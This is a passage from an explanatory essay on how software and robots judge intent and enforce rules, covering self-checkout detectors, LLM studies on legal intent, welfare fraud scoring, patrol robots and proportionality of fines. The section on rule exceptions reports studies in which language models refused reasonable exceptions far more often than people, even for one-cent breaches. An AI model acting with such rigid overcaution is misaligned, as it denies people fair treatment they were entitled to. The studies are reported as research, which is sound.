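Intending a result is harder to define. Roughly, a person intends a result if they would have had no reason to act as they did had that result been certain anyway. If EU(a) is the expected value of doing a, the person intends to affect an outcome O when:

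EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′) with O fixed as a would have left it

If several outcomes together motivate the person, the definition fixes them all at once, but only those needed to make the inequality true. In a made-up example, the first shopper values the £6 at 6 and the risk of getting caught at −1, while the second values the bus at 4 and the discomfort of not paying at −1.

| What happens | Wants to save £6 | Wants to catch the bus |
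|---|---|---|
| Bags the cheese unscanned | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Scans it and pays | 0 | 0 |
| Scans it but somehow pays nothing | 6 | −1 |
| Scans it but somehow catches the bus | 0 | 4 |

If the cheese were free anyway, the first shopper would do better to scan it (6 against 5), so this shopper intended to avoid paying. The second shopper would still have reason to skip the scan (3 against −1) unless the bus waited, so this shopper intended to catch the bus, and not paying was a known side effect. A further condition is that people can intend only results they thought possible. The third shopper saw no chance of leaving without paying, and so did not intend to.

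A camera records only the act in the first row. The other rows describe things that did not happen, and their values depend on what the shopper cared about.

Even complete knowledge of someone's mind might not settle what they intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that an agent can divert onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. The agent intended only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intended his death if one variable covers both. The result also depends on which alternatives are compared. The second shopper could have left the cheese at the till and still caught the bus. Compared with that option, the shopper also intended to take the cheese home, which is close to what a prosecutor would say.

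### Working backwards from behaviour

Since nobody can look up a shopper's beliefs and values, a program has to estimate them from what the shopper does. One method is inverse planning, which the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out in 2009. An ordinary planning program starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each goal is:

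P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(actions)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The second is how common the goal was to begin with. A thief is more likely than an honest customer to cover a barcode with a thumb while passing an item over the scanner, so seeing a shopper do this raises the probability of theft. How much it rises depends on how often honest customers hold items awkwardly.

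The method has particular trouble with slips, because it explains behaviour by assuming that people choose sensible ways of getting what they want, and forgetting to scan an item is not a sensible way of getting anything. Suppose that shoppers intend to steal one item in 2,000 and never scan the items they steal. If honest shoppers miss one item in 100, an unscanned item has about a 5 per cent chance of being stolen. If the programmer assumes that honest shoppers miss only one in 10,000, the software will put the chance at 83 per cent for the same shopper on the same film.

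### Self-checkouts

Suppose 10,000 shoppers each leave one item unscanned, 5 per cent of them deliberately. A detector correctly flags 90 per cent of the 500 deliberate cases, which is 450. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 9,500 accidental cases, which is 950. Although the detector is 90 per cent accurate overall, only 450 of the 1,400 shoppers it flags, or 32 per cent, acted deliberately.

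Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. The odds that a shopper left an item unscanned deliberately start at 1 to 19. The detector is nine times as likely to flag a thief as an honest shopper, so a flag raises the odds to 9 to 19. For 95 per cent of its flags to be right, the detector would have to flag only about one honest shopper in 400 while still catching 90 per cent of the thieves.

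The share of accusations that are right depends heavily on how many missed scans were deliberate. If 30 per cent were, 79 per cent of the accusations would be right. A shop seldom knows the true figure, because thieves don't report themselves, and a manager who believes that most missed scans are theft will trust the detector far too much.

Repetition is better evidence than a single clip. If honest shoppers miss something on 2 per cent of their visits and a thief does so on half of them, three visits in a row with an unscanned item are more than 15,000 times as likely for the thief. But an honest customer with a tremor or poor eyesight might miss something on 30 per cent of visits, and three in a row would then be less than five times as likely for the thief as for that customer. The shop would also have to identify its customers and keep records of their mistakes.

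Automated systems can often avoid the question of intent. In 2025 the British supermarket Tesco began using cameras at some self-checkouts to replay a missed scan on the screen and ask the customer to try again. Suppose that 99 per cent of the honest shoppers in the example then scan the item, and that 60 per cent of the thieves do too, out of caution. That leaves 95 honest shoppers and 200 thieves, so about two-thirds of the remaining cases are deliberate, twice the proportion among those the detector flagged. Staff would still need to check whether these remaining shoppers had seen the screen. The other 300 thieves pay for the item, so the shop doesn't need to decide whether they first missed the scan on purpose.

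### How well people sort guilty minds

How well people judge intent is a useful baseline for software. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary Americans could apply the Model Penal Code's categories. In one experiment, 201 adults each read 30 short stories about a man called John who causes harm. In one story, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, in which John acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly. Participants had the legal definitions in front of them and chose the one that fitted.

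| John's state of mind | Participants who identified it correctly |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Guessing would have given about 20 per cent accuracy, so participants had some grasp of every category, but they struggled with the middle three. Nine professors of criminal law sorted the same stories with 84 per cent accuracy. When other participants chose punishments without seeing the definitions, their average ratings for the knowing and reckless versions differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories. In one of those six, they punished the reckless version more.

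These people had an easier task than a juror or a camera, because the stories said what John was thinking. One version in which he acts recklessly says he knew there was a substantial risk to cyclists. Shen and colleagues point out that no witness testifies to that in a real trial, so jurors have to infer it from the act and its circumstances.

Knowing and reckless acts seem to involve different brain states. Jones, Montague and Yaffe found this difference in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* by applying machine learning to brain scans, but they scanned participants in a laboratory while the participants were making their decisions. A benefit agency investigating a past act has no scan of the person from that time.

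The low scores also create a problem for anyone building a detector, because developers usually train software on examples that people have labelled and measure its accuracy against such labels. If the labellers confuse knowing with reckless acts half the time, the software will learn to make the same mistakes, and a high accuracy score will show only that its output matches their labels.

### Videos of people failing

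*Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019) assembled the best-known collection of filmed accidents, 20,338 clips totaling more than 50 hours, from YouTube channels that compile "fail" videos. It set three tasks for software: deciding whether an action is intentional, finding the moment when it stops being intentional, and predicting a failure before it happens. According to the survey *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (2025), training a model to predict a video's playback speed improved its performance on these tasks.

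The labels came from paid online workers. The follow-up study *Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) explains that they marked when the action in each video began to change from goal-directed to unintentional. The workers judged how the action looked, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they had meant to do. Appearance is usually enough to tell that a man fell off a skateboard by accident, but a practised thief at a checkout will try to look absent-minded.

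The clips are also unusually easy to judge because people upload them when something has visibly gone wrong, and the person in the clip usually stumbles or grabs at the air. By contrast, a shopper who has forgotten a tin at the bottom of the trolley and one who has hidden it there both walk out calmly. One later benchmark in the survey includes pranks as well as failures. Pranks are a useful addition because they are deliberate for whoever set them up but accidents for the victim, so a single label for the whole clip would be wrong about one of them.

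Researchers now use models that answer questions about video. *IntentVLM* (2026) adapts the idea behind inverse planning to such a model. One of its two tests, IntentQA, pairs each video with a question about someone's intention and five possible answers, one of them correct. Multiple choice makes the problem more manageable because the right explanation is already listed. An official reviewing a clip has no such list and may never have thought of the true explanation, such as pain from a passenger's seatbelt.

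*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) tested models on videos that show people only as moving dots. The models could infer the intentions behind the same actions they could name, as one would expect if a model first recognises the action and then supplies the usual reason for it. For example, somebody waving probably wants attention. This approach works poorly for enforcement, where the action is already known and the dispute is over which of several reasons lay behind it.

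None of these tests compares hidden theft with honest forgetting, so they don't show how well the newest models would tell the two apart at a checkout. Better models will surely recognise actions more reliably and notice more small cues, but they will still be unable to distinguish a thief from a forgetful shopper when both behave identically on video.

### Language models as judges of intent

A written account contains more evidence than a silent clip. A claimant can explain that she typed her net pay in the box for gross pay, and a language model can read the explanation alongside the payslip. Researchers have mostly tested how such models judge intent when given the facts.

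*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. GPT-4's answers were the closest to people's, but the models tended to exaggerate effects found in humans, partly because their answers varied less.

People tend to see harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, which psychologists call the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested for this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In one of its 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. Each model rated each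 scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in an earlier study.

Before they were trained to follow instructions, the models rated good and bad side effects about the same. After that training, all three rated the bad ones as more intentional. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, Bill did not intend the deaths, because he would have released the gadget even if it were harmless. He is still very much to blame, since he knew what would happen, and his state of mind would count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code. A model that rates bad side effects as more intentional might treat a claimant's mistake as more deliberate when it leads to a larger overpayment, much as Dutch tax officials did without a language model. It might do so even if the claimant could not have known how large the overpayment would be.

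Legal experts may also judge an act as more intentional when its side effects are very bad than when they are only somewhat bad, according to earlier research described by Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues in *Not as Bad as Painted?*. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) suggests holding models to a more objective standard than people, so that a bad outcome does not affect the models' judgments of intent. This may be achievable, since Raimondi and colleagues removed the effect from a trained model by copying the original model's internal activity into a single critical layer, which cannot be done with a person.

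A more serious problem appears when the facts come from the accuser. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tested language models on 3,412 judgments from South Korean criminal courts. The models had to decide whether the act met the definition of the crime, whether anything justified it, and whether the defendant was personally to blame. GPT-4.1 mini found 60 per cent of the acquitted defendants guilty, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77 per cent. Jeong and Lee attribute these errors to the judgments' descriptions of the facts, which largely follow the prosecution's account.

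One proposed remedy is to have the model judging the case also play a defence lawyer who challenges each step. With the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, this cut wrongful findings of guilt from 84 to 17 per cent but raised the share of guilty defendants cleared from 10 to 31 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini's results barely changed, and Llama 3.1 8B's wrongful findings of guilt rose from 37 to 46 per cent. A lawyer who always argues for innocence can make a judge more likely to acquit without making the judge better at telling who is innocent.

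In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this difference. They built 11,478 pairs of nearly identical Chinese criminal cases that differ in one decisive fact, which might concern the act itself, a justification or the defendant's culpability. A judge should convict in one case and acquit in the other. The models they tested, Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B, sometimes convicted in both. Adjusting a model's internal activity enough to correct the wrongful conviction often weakened the correct one too. Their full method limits this effect.

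Most of the models in these studies are small, and the strongest models available at the end of 2026 might do considerably better. But a benefit agency's file usually begins with the agency's own suspicion. If nobody has asked the claimant what happened, even a better model will have only the agency's account to work from.

Negligence may suit software better than the other mental states because it does not require awareness of the risk (*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, 2021). A program could assess it by comparing conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), models' judgments of negligence resembled those of ordinary people, giving more weight to what others normally do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. Courts treat common practice only as evidence, though, since everyone in a trade may be careless in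 the same way. For a claimant who misread a form, what others normally do seems a fair starting point if the agency knows how many other people misread it.

### When a rule should bend

Recognising an honest mistake helps only if the decision-maker then treats the person differently. Early language models were poor at making such allowances. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a summer camp that bans cannonballing into the pool to keep the nearby art dry. When the art was already wet and ruined, 70 per cent of people accepted a child's cannonball, but OpenAI's InstructGPT did not, because it broke the rule.

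DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared 303 people with 13 later models:

- **OpenAI:** o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini
- **Meta:** Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout
- **Google DeepMind:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash Lite
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5

Each scenario described a rule and a breach of it, which varied from trivial to large. In one, a family's monthly income was a dollar above the $150 limit for receiving food stamps immediately, and 79 per cent of people would have given them the food stamps anyway. In another, a driver at a red light on an empty road saw someone faint on the pavement ahead, and 83 per cent would have driven through to help. The models refused to make an exception far more often than people did, and were often as strict about a one-cent breach as about a large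 one. The Gemini models were the most flexible, and the red light was among the scenarios in which models were most willing to make an exception.

Asking a model to reason step by step helped only slightly, and asking it to apply an ethical theory mostly produced new justifications for refusing. Training on people's decisions worked better. Before training, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by 43 percentage points on average. Training on yes-or-no answers reduced the gap to 29 points, and training on 50 answers with reasons reduced it to 16. The improvement also carried over to scenarios the model had not seen.

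Agreement with the public may be the wrong goal for a benefit officer. An officer who pays a family more than the legal limit may be acting unlawfully, even out of kindness, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely than laypeople. The scenarios also present the excuse as fact, so a student who hands in an essay at 2.30 p.m. really did think that "12pm" meant midnight. The experiment therefore measures how a model treats a mistake already known to be honest, which an enforcement agency would first have to establish.

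In related tests of newer models, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that 19 of 22 followed the rule by default, and that newer releases from most companies did so more firmly. But most of the models moved towards breaking the rule when the scenario added emotional pressure, a personal relationship or a better outcome. That is encouraging if the added detail is a real emergency, but less so if it lets a claimant who writes well avoid a penalty that one who writes badly has to pay.

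Complicated rules cause a different kind of failure. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and its tests included sets of 200 rules. It reports that models sometimes found the relevant facts but applied an exception backwards. In a penalty scheme, that could mean fining the people the exception protects.

### Fraud labels in Rotterdam and Sweden

Many agencies use a simpler kind of software that predicts which claims are worth checking. Rotterdam used such software to rank its welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and reported in 2023 that the city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations, whose results did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a similar model for the benefit it pays to parents who stay home with a sick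 child. Its records also did not separate fraud from mistakes, yet Amnesty International said in 2024 that investigators assumed criminal intent when they approached the people with the highest scores.

Such a model cannot learn intent, however much data the agency gives it. If x stands for everything the agency knows about a person, the model estimates:

P(wrong claim | x) = P(fraud | x) + P(mistake | x)

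The records show how many claims were wrong, but not how many of those were deliberate. In a group of 100 recipients with irregular wages, 30 might have made a wrong claim, three of them deliberately. In a group of 100 with steady incomes, six might have made a wrong claim, five of them deliberately. A model trained on these records would give the first group a risk of 30 per cent and the second a risk of 6 per cent. Those figures are accurate for wrong claims overall, so an agency that wants to correct payments should start with the first group, but one looking for fraud should start with the second.

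Better labels would help, but they are hard to get. Criminal convictions are a more reliable sign of intent, although they are few and cover only people an agency chose to prosecute. Officials' own findings are more plentiful, but a model trained on Michigan's would have learned to identify people who missed letters rather than people who committed fraud. An agency could investigate a random sample of claims thoroughly, interview the claimants and record mistakes separately from fraud. That would be slow and expensive, and many cases would remain uncertain.

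### The hurried official

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that the alternative is more often a busy clerk than a wise judge with time to deliberate. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues) examines how people's moral reactions shape the way they apply rules, particularly when they decide by intuition, as a clerk in a hurry must. Dutch tax staff had to look for intent without questioning the parents. A program could at least read every page and ask every claimant for an explanation. Its makers can also run it on thousands of test cases, measure its errors and correct them everywhere at once.

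Whether the detector would do better than a person depends on which errors matter. A shop worker who reviewed the same 10,000 unscanned items, caught 60 per cent of the thieves and wrongly accused 2 per cent of the honest shoppers would accuse 300 thieves and 190 innocent people. The detector finds 150 more thieves but accuses 760 more innocent people, a trade few shops would accept. If the worker were careless or prejudiced enough to accuse 15 per cent of honest shoppers, the detector would both catch more thieves and accuse fewer innocent people. A shop can't tell which kind of worker it employs without testing its workers too, on cases where the truth is known, and shops and agencies rarely do that.

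The same detector is much more useful for clearing people. It clears 8,600 of the shoppers, and 99.4 per cent of them (8,550) are honest, compared with 95 per cent of all shoppers. Fifty thieves would go undetected, and others might learn what the detector misses, so the shop would have to keep testing it. But staff would have 1,400 cases to look into instead of 10,000, so they could spend about seven times as long asking each shopper what happened.

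## Patrol robots

A patrol robot can speak to people while they are still breaking a rule, which gives them a chance to stop. A shop can send someone to ask a customer about an unscanned item, but a roadside camera cannot ask a driver anything, and its notice may arrive weeks later.

A patrol robot may observe, report to a person, warn the public or issue penalties. The K5 in the United States, Xavier in Singapore and the T2 in Hangzhou, China, observe, report and warn, but people decide on any penalty. Hartzog and colleagues would still count these robots as automated law enforcement, because their definition includes systems that respond to a suspected crime only by warning the person or informing the police.

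### Three robots and what they look for

The K5 is a wheeled machine about five feet tall that weighs 300 pounds (136 kg). Its maker, the Californian company Knightscope, supplies it to places such as car parks and campuses. Xavier patrolled a busy town centre in Singapore for three weeks in September 2021, in a trial that HTX (2021), a government technology agency, ran with four other public bodies. The T2 stands 1.88 metres tall and directs traffic with mechanical arms. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the technology firm SUPCON Information has deployed 15 T2s in Hangzhou since May.

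| Robot | What it detects | What it does | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K5 | People, number plates and electronic devices | Alerts staff and broadcasts warnings | Remote staff, then guards or police |
| Xavier | Smoking in prohibited areas, illegal hawking, badly parked bicycles, groups of more than five, and motorcycles and motorised mobility devices on footpaths | Alerts a control centre and displays a message | Public officers |
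| T2 | Riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line, and pedestrians crossing against the signal | Speaks a reminder and reports people who ignore it | Traffic police |

Most of the behaviours on Xavier's list are visible. To recognise smoking, its software looked for a person's posture and the outline of a cigarette, according to The Star's *Autonomous robots to weed out ‘undesirable social behaviours’ in Singapore* (2021). The limit of five people was a pandemic rule. It is easier to count six people on camera than to determine whether they are together or waiting for the same lift.

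The K5 mostly detects that somebody is present, which is a weaker sign of wrongdoing. Robotics and Automation News (2023) reports that it can use number plates to pick out cars that do not belong in a car park. But trespass depends on permission, and a visitor in a borrowed car may have permission that nobody entered in the system.

*Meet the Autonomous Security Force*, by Knightscope's chief executive, Li (2026), sets out seven levels of response. At the first three, machines detect an event, software dismisses it if it seems routine, and automated warnings go out if it does not. A remote analyst checks the event at the fourth level, and a supervisor decides at the fifth whether to escalate it. At the last two, a guard on site and then the police respond.

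A person can therefore receive a warning before any human has looked at the case. *The Autonomous Security Force*, Knightscope's page for customers, says a machine "cannot make the judgment call that matters". Telling someone to move on is a smaller judgment than calling the police, but it can still be wrong. For example, a robot might warn a woman who is waiting for a taxi at midnight, and she may not know she can ignore the warning.

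### Three reminders in Hangzhou

At a Hangzhou junction during the evening rush hour, a rider stopped past the stop line. A robot addressed him as "the gentleman in black", asked him to move back and thanked him for his cooperation. He did so immediately, according to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). If a rider does not correct the violation after three reminders, the system sends a record of it to a police early warning centre. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) notes that enforcement stays with human officers.

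This arrangement resembles France's right to error, because a person who corrects the breach faces no further action. The robot does not have to determine whether the rider overshot the line on purpose. A warning also arrives in time to be useful, unlike the seven fines that Tom, the Western Australian driver, received for detections on a single day.

Mistaken warnings also do less harm than mistaken fines. SUPCON puts the accuracy of its violation recognition above 95 per cent. If that means 5 per cent of the warnings were wrong, about 8,500 of the 170,000 issued by August went to people who had broken no rule. Most of them lost a few seconds and perhaps felt embarrassed, whereas 8,500 mistaken fines would have caused a scandal.

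It is less clear how well the reminders work. According to SUPCON, the robots have contributed to a drop of over 40 per cent in the number of riders without helmets and vehicles over the stop line each month. Reuters could not verify the company's figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. Even if the fall is real, riders may have been reacting to the cameras or the prospect of a police record rather than to the reminders.

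The number of warnings is a poor guide to how riders behave. By late June the squad had issued just over 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service, or only about 43 hours per robot over eight weeks. By 20 August the total was nearly seven times as high. SUPCON now says the robots work 11 hours a day, so longer hours could explain much of the increase.

The three-reminder rule can mistake a failure to respond for defiance, much as Michigan's unemployment agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. Suppose a rider with good hearing misses one spoken reminder in five because of traffic noise. If the misses are independent, that rider will miss three in a row only once in 125 times, so three failures to respond look like defiance. But a deaf rider may miss all three for the same reason, in which case repeating the message adds no evidence of defiance. Other riders may not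 realise that "the gentleman in black" refers to them, or may be unable to reverse because a van is behind them.

A police officer could catch these mistakes by checking what was behind the rider and asking the rider before imposing a penalty. The robot could help by showing a picture of the vehicle and the stop line on its screen, although a rider facing the traffic lights might not see it.

### When nobody enforces the warning

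In Tempe, Arizona, a robot made by Daxbot ordered an onlooker to "leave the premises". A video of the onlooker outwitting it appeared on *America's Funniest Home Videos*. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* quotes Adam Pioth, who posted the video. He said that he often visited the robots, and that they eventually stopped shouting that he was trespassing and would instead "stop, look at me, and then just keep going really slow."

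People will probably obey a robot less once they learn that ignoring it has no consequences. Hangzhou's robots have police backing, which may make their reminders more effective but also makes a mistaken report more serious.

American patrol robot deployments often do not last. In an investigation published with 404 Media, the nonprofit news organisation Proof News found evidence of at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Dublin, Ohio, retired its K5 robot less than ten months into a two-year pilot. The city had spent more than $67,000, and the robot had led to no arrests, tickets or criminal cases, according to *Ohio robot cop retires after zero arrests* (Knutsson, 2026). The city said the robot had not fully met its operational needs. The lack of arrests alone does not prove that it failed, since a robot that deterred every offender would also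 lead to none.

San Antonio's airport turned down a $21,000 annual lease on a patrol robot after a one-month test in which it had trouble navigating and was slow to respond to door alarms. In Salem, Oregon, three Daxbots patrolled a car park for three months, photographing vehicles that broke its rules and sharing data with the police. Complaints have been far lower since the pilot ended, but a police sergeant could not say whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices had caused the drop.

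SUPCON says nearly 50 robots are working in about eight Chinese cities, and it expects the number to reach almost 200 by the end of 2026. People's Daily Online's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026) reports that Jingzhou, in central China, put a robot called Xiao'an on duty on 3 October. The robot directs vehicles with standard hand signals in time with the traffic lights.

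### The toddler at Stanford Shopping Center

On 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy named Harwin Cheng collided at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The centre had introduced the robots the year before to alert authorities to abnormal noises, sudden changes in the environment and known criminals, according to *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016).

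His mother, Tiffany Teng, said that the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving forward over his right foot. She said she got in front of it and tried to push it back. Fortune (2016) reported that the foot swelled but was not broken. A security guard told the family that a robot had hurt another child days earlier.

Knightscope (2016) gave a different account in a public incident report. It said that the boy left his guardians and ran towards the machine, which veered left to avoid him. He then "ran backwards directly into the front quarter of the machine", the machine stopped, and he fell. The company apologised for a "freakish accident" and said that its robots had travelled more than 25,000 miles without any other reported incident.

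The company's accounts also differ. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company says the robot veered away and stopped, and that the boy then looked back at his parents and ran into it. In the written report, the robot stopped only when he hit it. The order matters because the robot could not have rolled over the boy's foot if it had already stopped.

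Knightscope relied partly on its sensor data, which showed no vibration alert and no motor fault of the kind an obstacle would cause. This supports the company only if a toddler's foot would reliably set off one of those sensors. A 136 kg machine might roll over something so small without straining its motors, and the incident report mentions no test of this. Teng's photographs showed her son's injuries but not exactly how he got them. The public evidence does not establish whether the robot ran over him, though the swollen foot fits her account somewhat better.

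The robot had nearly 30 sensors, including lasers and sonar, with a range from less than an inch to over 300 feet. It could probably have measured where the boy was and how fast he was moving, but it could not have predicted where he would go next. His parents could not have predicted that either, since toddlers change direction suddenly and fall over often. Steering around a pedestrian works well if the pedestrian keeps going roughly the same way, but it is much riskier with a child who has recently learned to walk.

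The robot could have been safer without predicting his path. K5s typically travelled at about 1 mph, or 45 centimetres a second, slow enough to stop whenever they detected someone very small within a few metres. A robot that did this might spend much of a Saturday afternoon standing still, which would annoy a customer paying for patrols. A child could still run into the stationary robot and get a bruise.

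Even if the company's account is correct, the boy was not at fault. California law treats children under five as incapable of negligence, a civil counterpart to the minimum age of criminal responsibility. A company that sends a heavy machine through a shopping centre has to expect that toddlers will not be careful around it.

### Children who blocked a robot in Japan

Older children may get in a robot's way deliberately. In a study published in 2015, Japanese researchers had a robot patrol a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside. Some children kept obstructing it, and a few insulted, kicked or punched it.

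The researchers built a statistical model of when abuse was likely, using how long people had been interacting with the robot, how many others were nearby and how tall they were. They counted anyone shorter than 1.4 metres as a child. They combined the model with a simulation of pedestrians so that the robot could estimate the risk of each route and move towards taller people before abuse started. In trials in the real shopping complex, this reduced the abuse.

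The method worked without identifying which children meant harm or reporting anyone. Having adults nearby was enough to change how the children behaved.

A related study suggests why punishment would have been a poor response. Over 13 days of observation in a shopping centre, researchers interviewed 23 children who had seriously abused a robot. Most said they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed what they were doing. About half thought the robot could perceive the abuse. The sample was small, and the children may not have given a stranger their full reasons. But software that flagged these incidents as criminal damage would not have accounted for their curiosity, and many of the children may not have thought of the robot as property.

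Korean researchers tested a gentler sanction with Shelly, a tortoise-like robot that pauses the game by pulling its head and limbs into its shell when children mistreat it. In an early evaluation, this reduced the abuse and kept the children interested, as long as the robot hid for a suitable length of time. A patrol robot would need a different sanction, but the result suggests that a brief, immediate consequence can work on children without anyone recording their names.

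Height was a reasonable way to recognise children in Osaka, where a mistake only sent the robot in another direction, but it would be a bad basis for a police record. Many twelve-year-olds are taller than 1.4 metres, and adults in wheelchairs are usually below that height. A robot using this threshold would treat many seated adults as children and move away from them, which would be insulting even if it did no other harm.

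### People who cannot answer or move aside

When a person does not respond to a warning, a fixed camera records them, but a robot may repeat the warning, flash its lights or block their way. The person may not respond because they are deaf, do not speak the language, have dementia or are having a stroke. The K5 carries four strobe lights as a deterrent. Flashing lights can distress some autistic people and, at certain rates, trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

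Knightscope's Stacy Stephens argues that a robot calms confrontations because it lets staff talk to a hostile suspect without sending a guard, who might make matters worse. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a security firm in Ohio, thinks that calming people requires a human touch. Both have services to sell, and they may be right about different people. A drunk man looking for a fight might lose interest if there is nobody to hit, but a frightened woman with dementia may need someone to take her arm.

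A robot can also be an obstacle. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road. A patrol robot stopped in the same place would have blocked her too.

Little has been published about how patrol robots treat children and disabled people. HTX did not explain in its announcement how Xavier would distinguish a motorised wheelchair, which is allowed on Singapore's footpaths, from an e-scooter, which is not. Chinese provinces commonly let an adult carry one child on an e-bike, with varying age limits, but neither AsiaOne nor People's Daily Online mentions how the T2 distinguishes a permitted child from a passenger who is too old. SUPCON's 95 per cent accuracy figure does not show how often the robot is wrong about children or disabled people.

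Operators could test robots before putting them on the street by asking wheelchair users, deaf people and families with young children to walk or ride past. They could then publish how often the robots wrongly warned each group and how often people in each group missed a correct warning. They should also test how long people need to respond. A robot can wait 30 seconds as easily as five, so operators have little reason to set its timer for the quickest person.

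Since September 2025, at least nine American cities have hired Daxbot to check with robots whether their pavements comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act. If a robot reports a ramp that is too steep, the city has to fix it whether or not the builder made it that way on purpose.

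## Proportionality of automated penalties

Proportionality requires that a penalty or measure be no heavier than its aim and the person's fault justify. In sentencing, the penalty must fit the wrong and the offender's fault. In European public law, a measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary (no milder measure would work as well) and balanced, with harm to the person not out of proportion to the public benefit. Hangzhou's robots try a milder measure first, reminding a rider three times before they report anything, but a camera system usually goes straight from a photograph to a fixed fine.

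The penalty someone deserves can be larger or smaller than the one needed for deterrence. Someone who knowingly parks across a fire exit may deserve a £200 fine even though £50 would have been enough to stop them. A heavy fine for missing a faded road sign might keep thousands of other drivers alert, but the driver who missed it did very little wrong.

### When a fixed fine is too high

In March 2009 Hungarian customs officers stopped Márton Urbán as he drove a lorry towards Romania. They checked 15 discs from his tachograph, the device that records a lorry driver's hours, and found that one lacked the kilometre reading at the end of the journey. Although the missing figure was in his cargo papers, they fined him 100,000 forints (about €332), almost a month's average net pay in Hungary, because a decree set the same fine for every breach of the rules on discs.

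In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber), 9 February 2012* (2012), known as *Urbán*, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted strict liability because it encourages drivers to follow the rules and road safety is a matter of public interest. The court rejected the flat-rate fine because Urbán's omission had little or no effect on safety and officials had no power to reduce the amount. A legislature may therefore ignore fault when it defines a breach, but officials must be able to consider the circumstances when they set the fine.

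Road tolls have produced several similar cases. In one, a lorry driver missed a motorway exit because of a navigation error and drove five kilometres too far. The Budapest Business Journal's *EU court rules motorway fines violate principle of proportionality* puts the fine at about 150,000 forints. In *Link Logistik N&N* (2018), a lorry was on a Hungarian toll road without a ticket at 19.34, and by 19.52 the driver had paid the full toll of about €63 on his own initiative. The records showed the payment, but the police still fined his company about €532, the same amount the tariff set for not paying at all. The Budapest police chief explained that the law did not let officials consider fairness.

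The court held in 2018 that companies could not rely directly on the proportionality rule in the toll directive. Its Grand Chamber later changed that approach, as eucrim's *Case C-384/17* notes, so national courts can now reduce an excessive fine without waiting for parliament to change the law. In November 2024 the court also found Bulgaria's electronic toll tickets disproportionate, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site. Bulgaria's government responded with a bill to replace fixed fines with ranges. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria's government approves proposed changes to Road Traffic Act* lists fines of 116 to 1,800 leva for not paying a toll and 87 to 1,500 leva for paying for the wrong stretch of road.

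Under Article 49(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the severity of a penalty must not be disproportionate to the offence. According to *CJEU Case C-590/24 / Judgment*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the article permits a range of fines if the authority weighs the nature, seriousness, circumstances and consequences of the breach. Software can pick a fine within a range, but it can use only the circumstances that somebody has recorded. The Charter binds national governments only when they apply EU law, as they do with tachographs and tolls, so it usually doesn't cover an ordinary speeding ticket.

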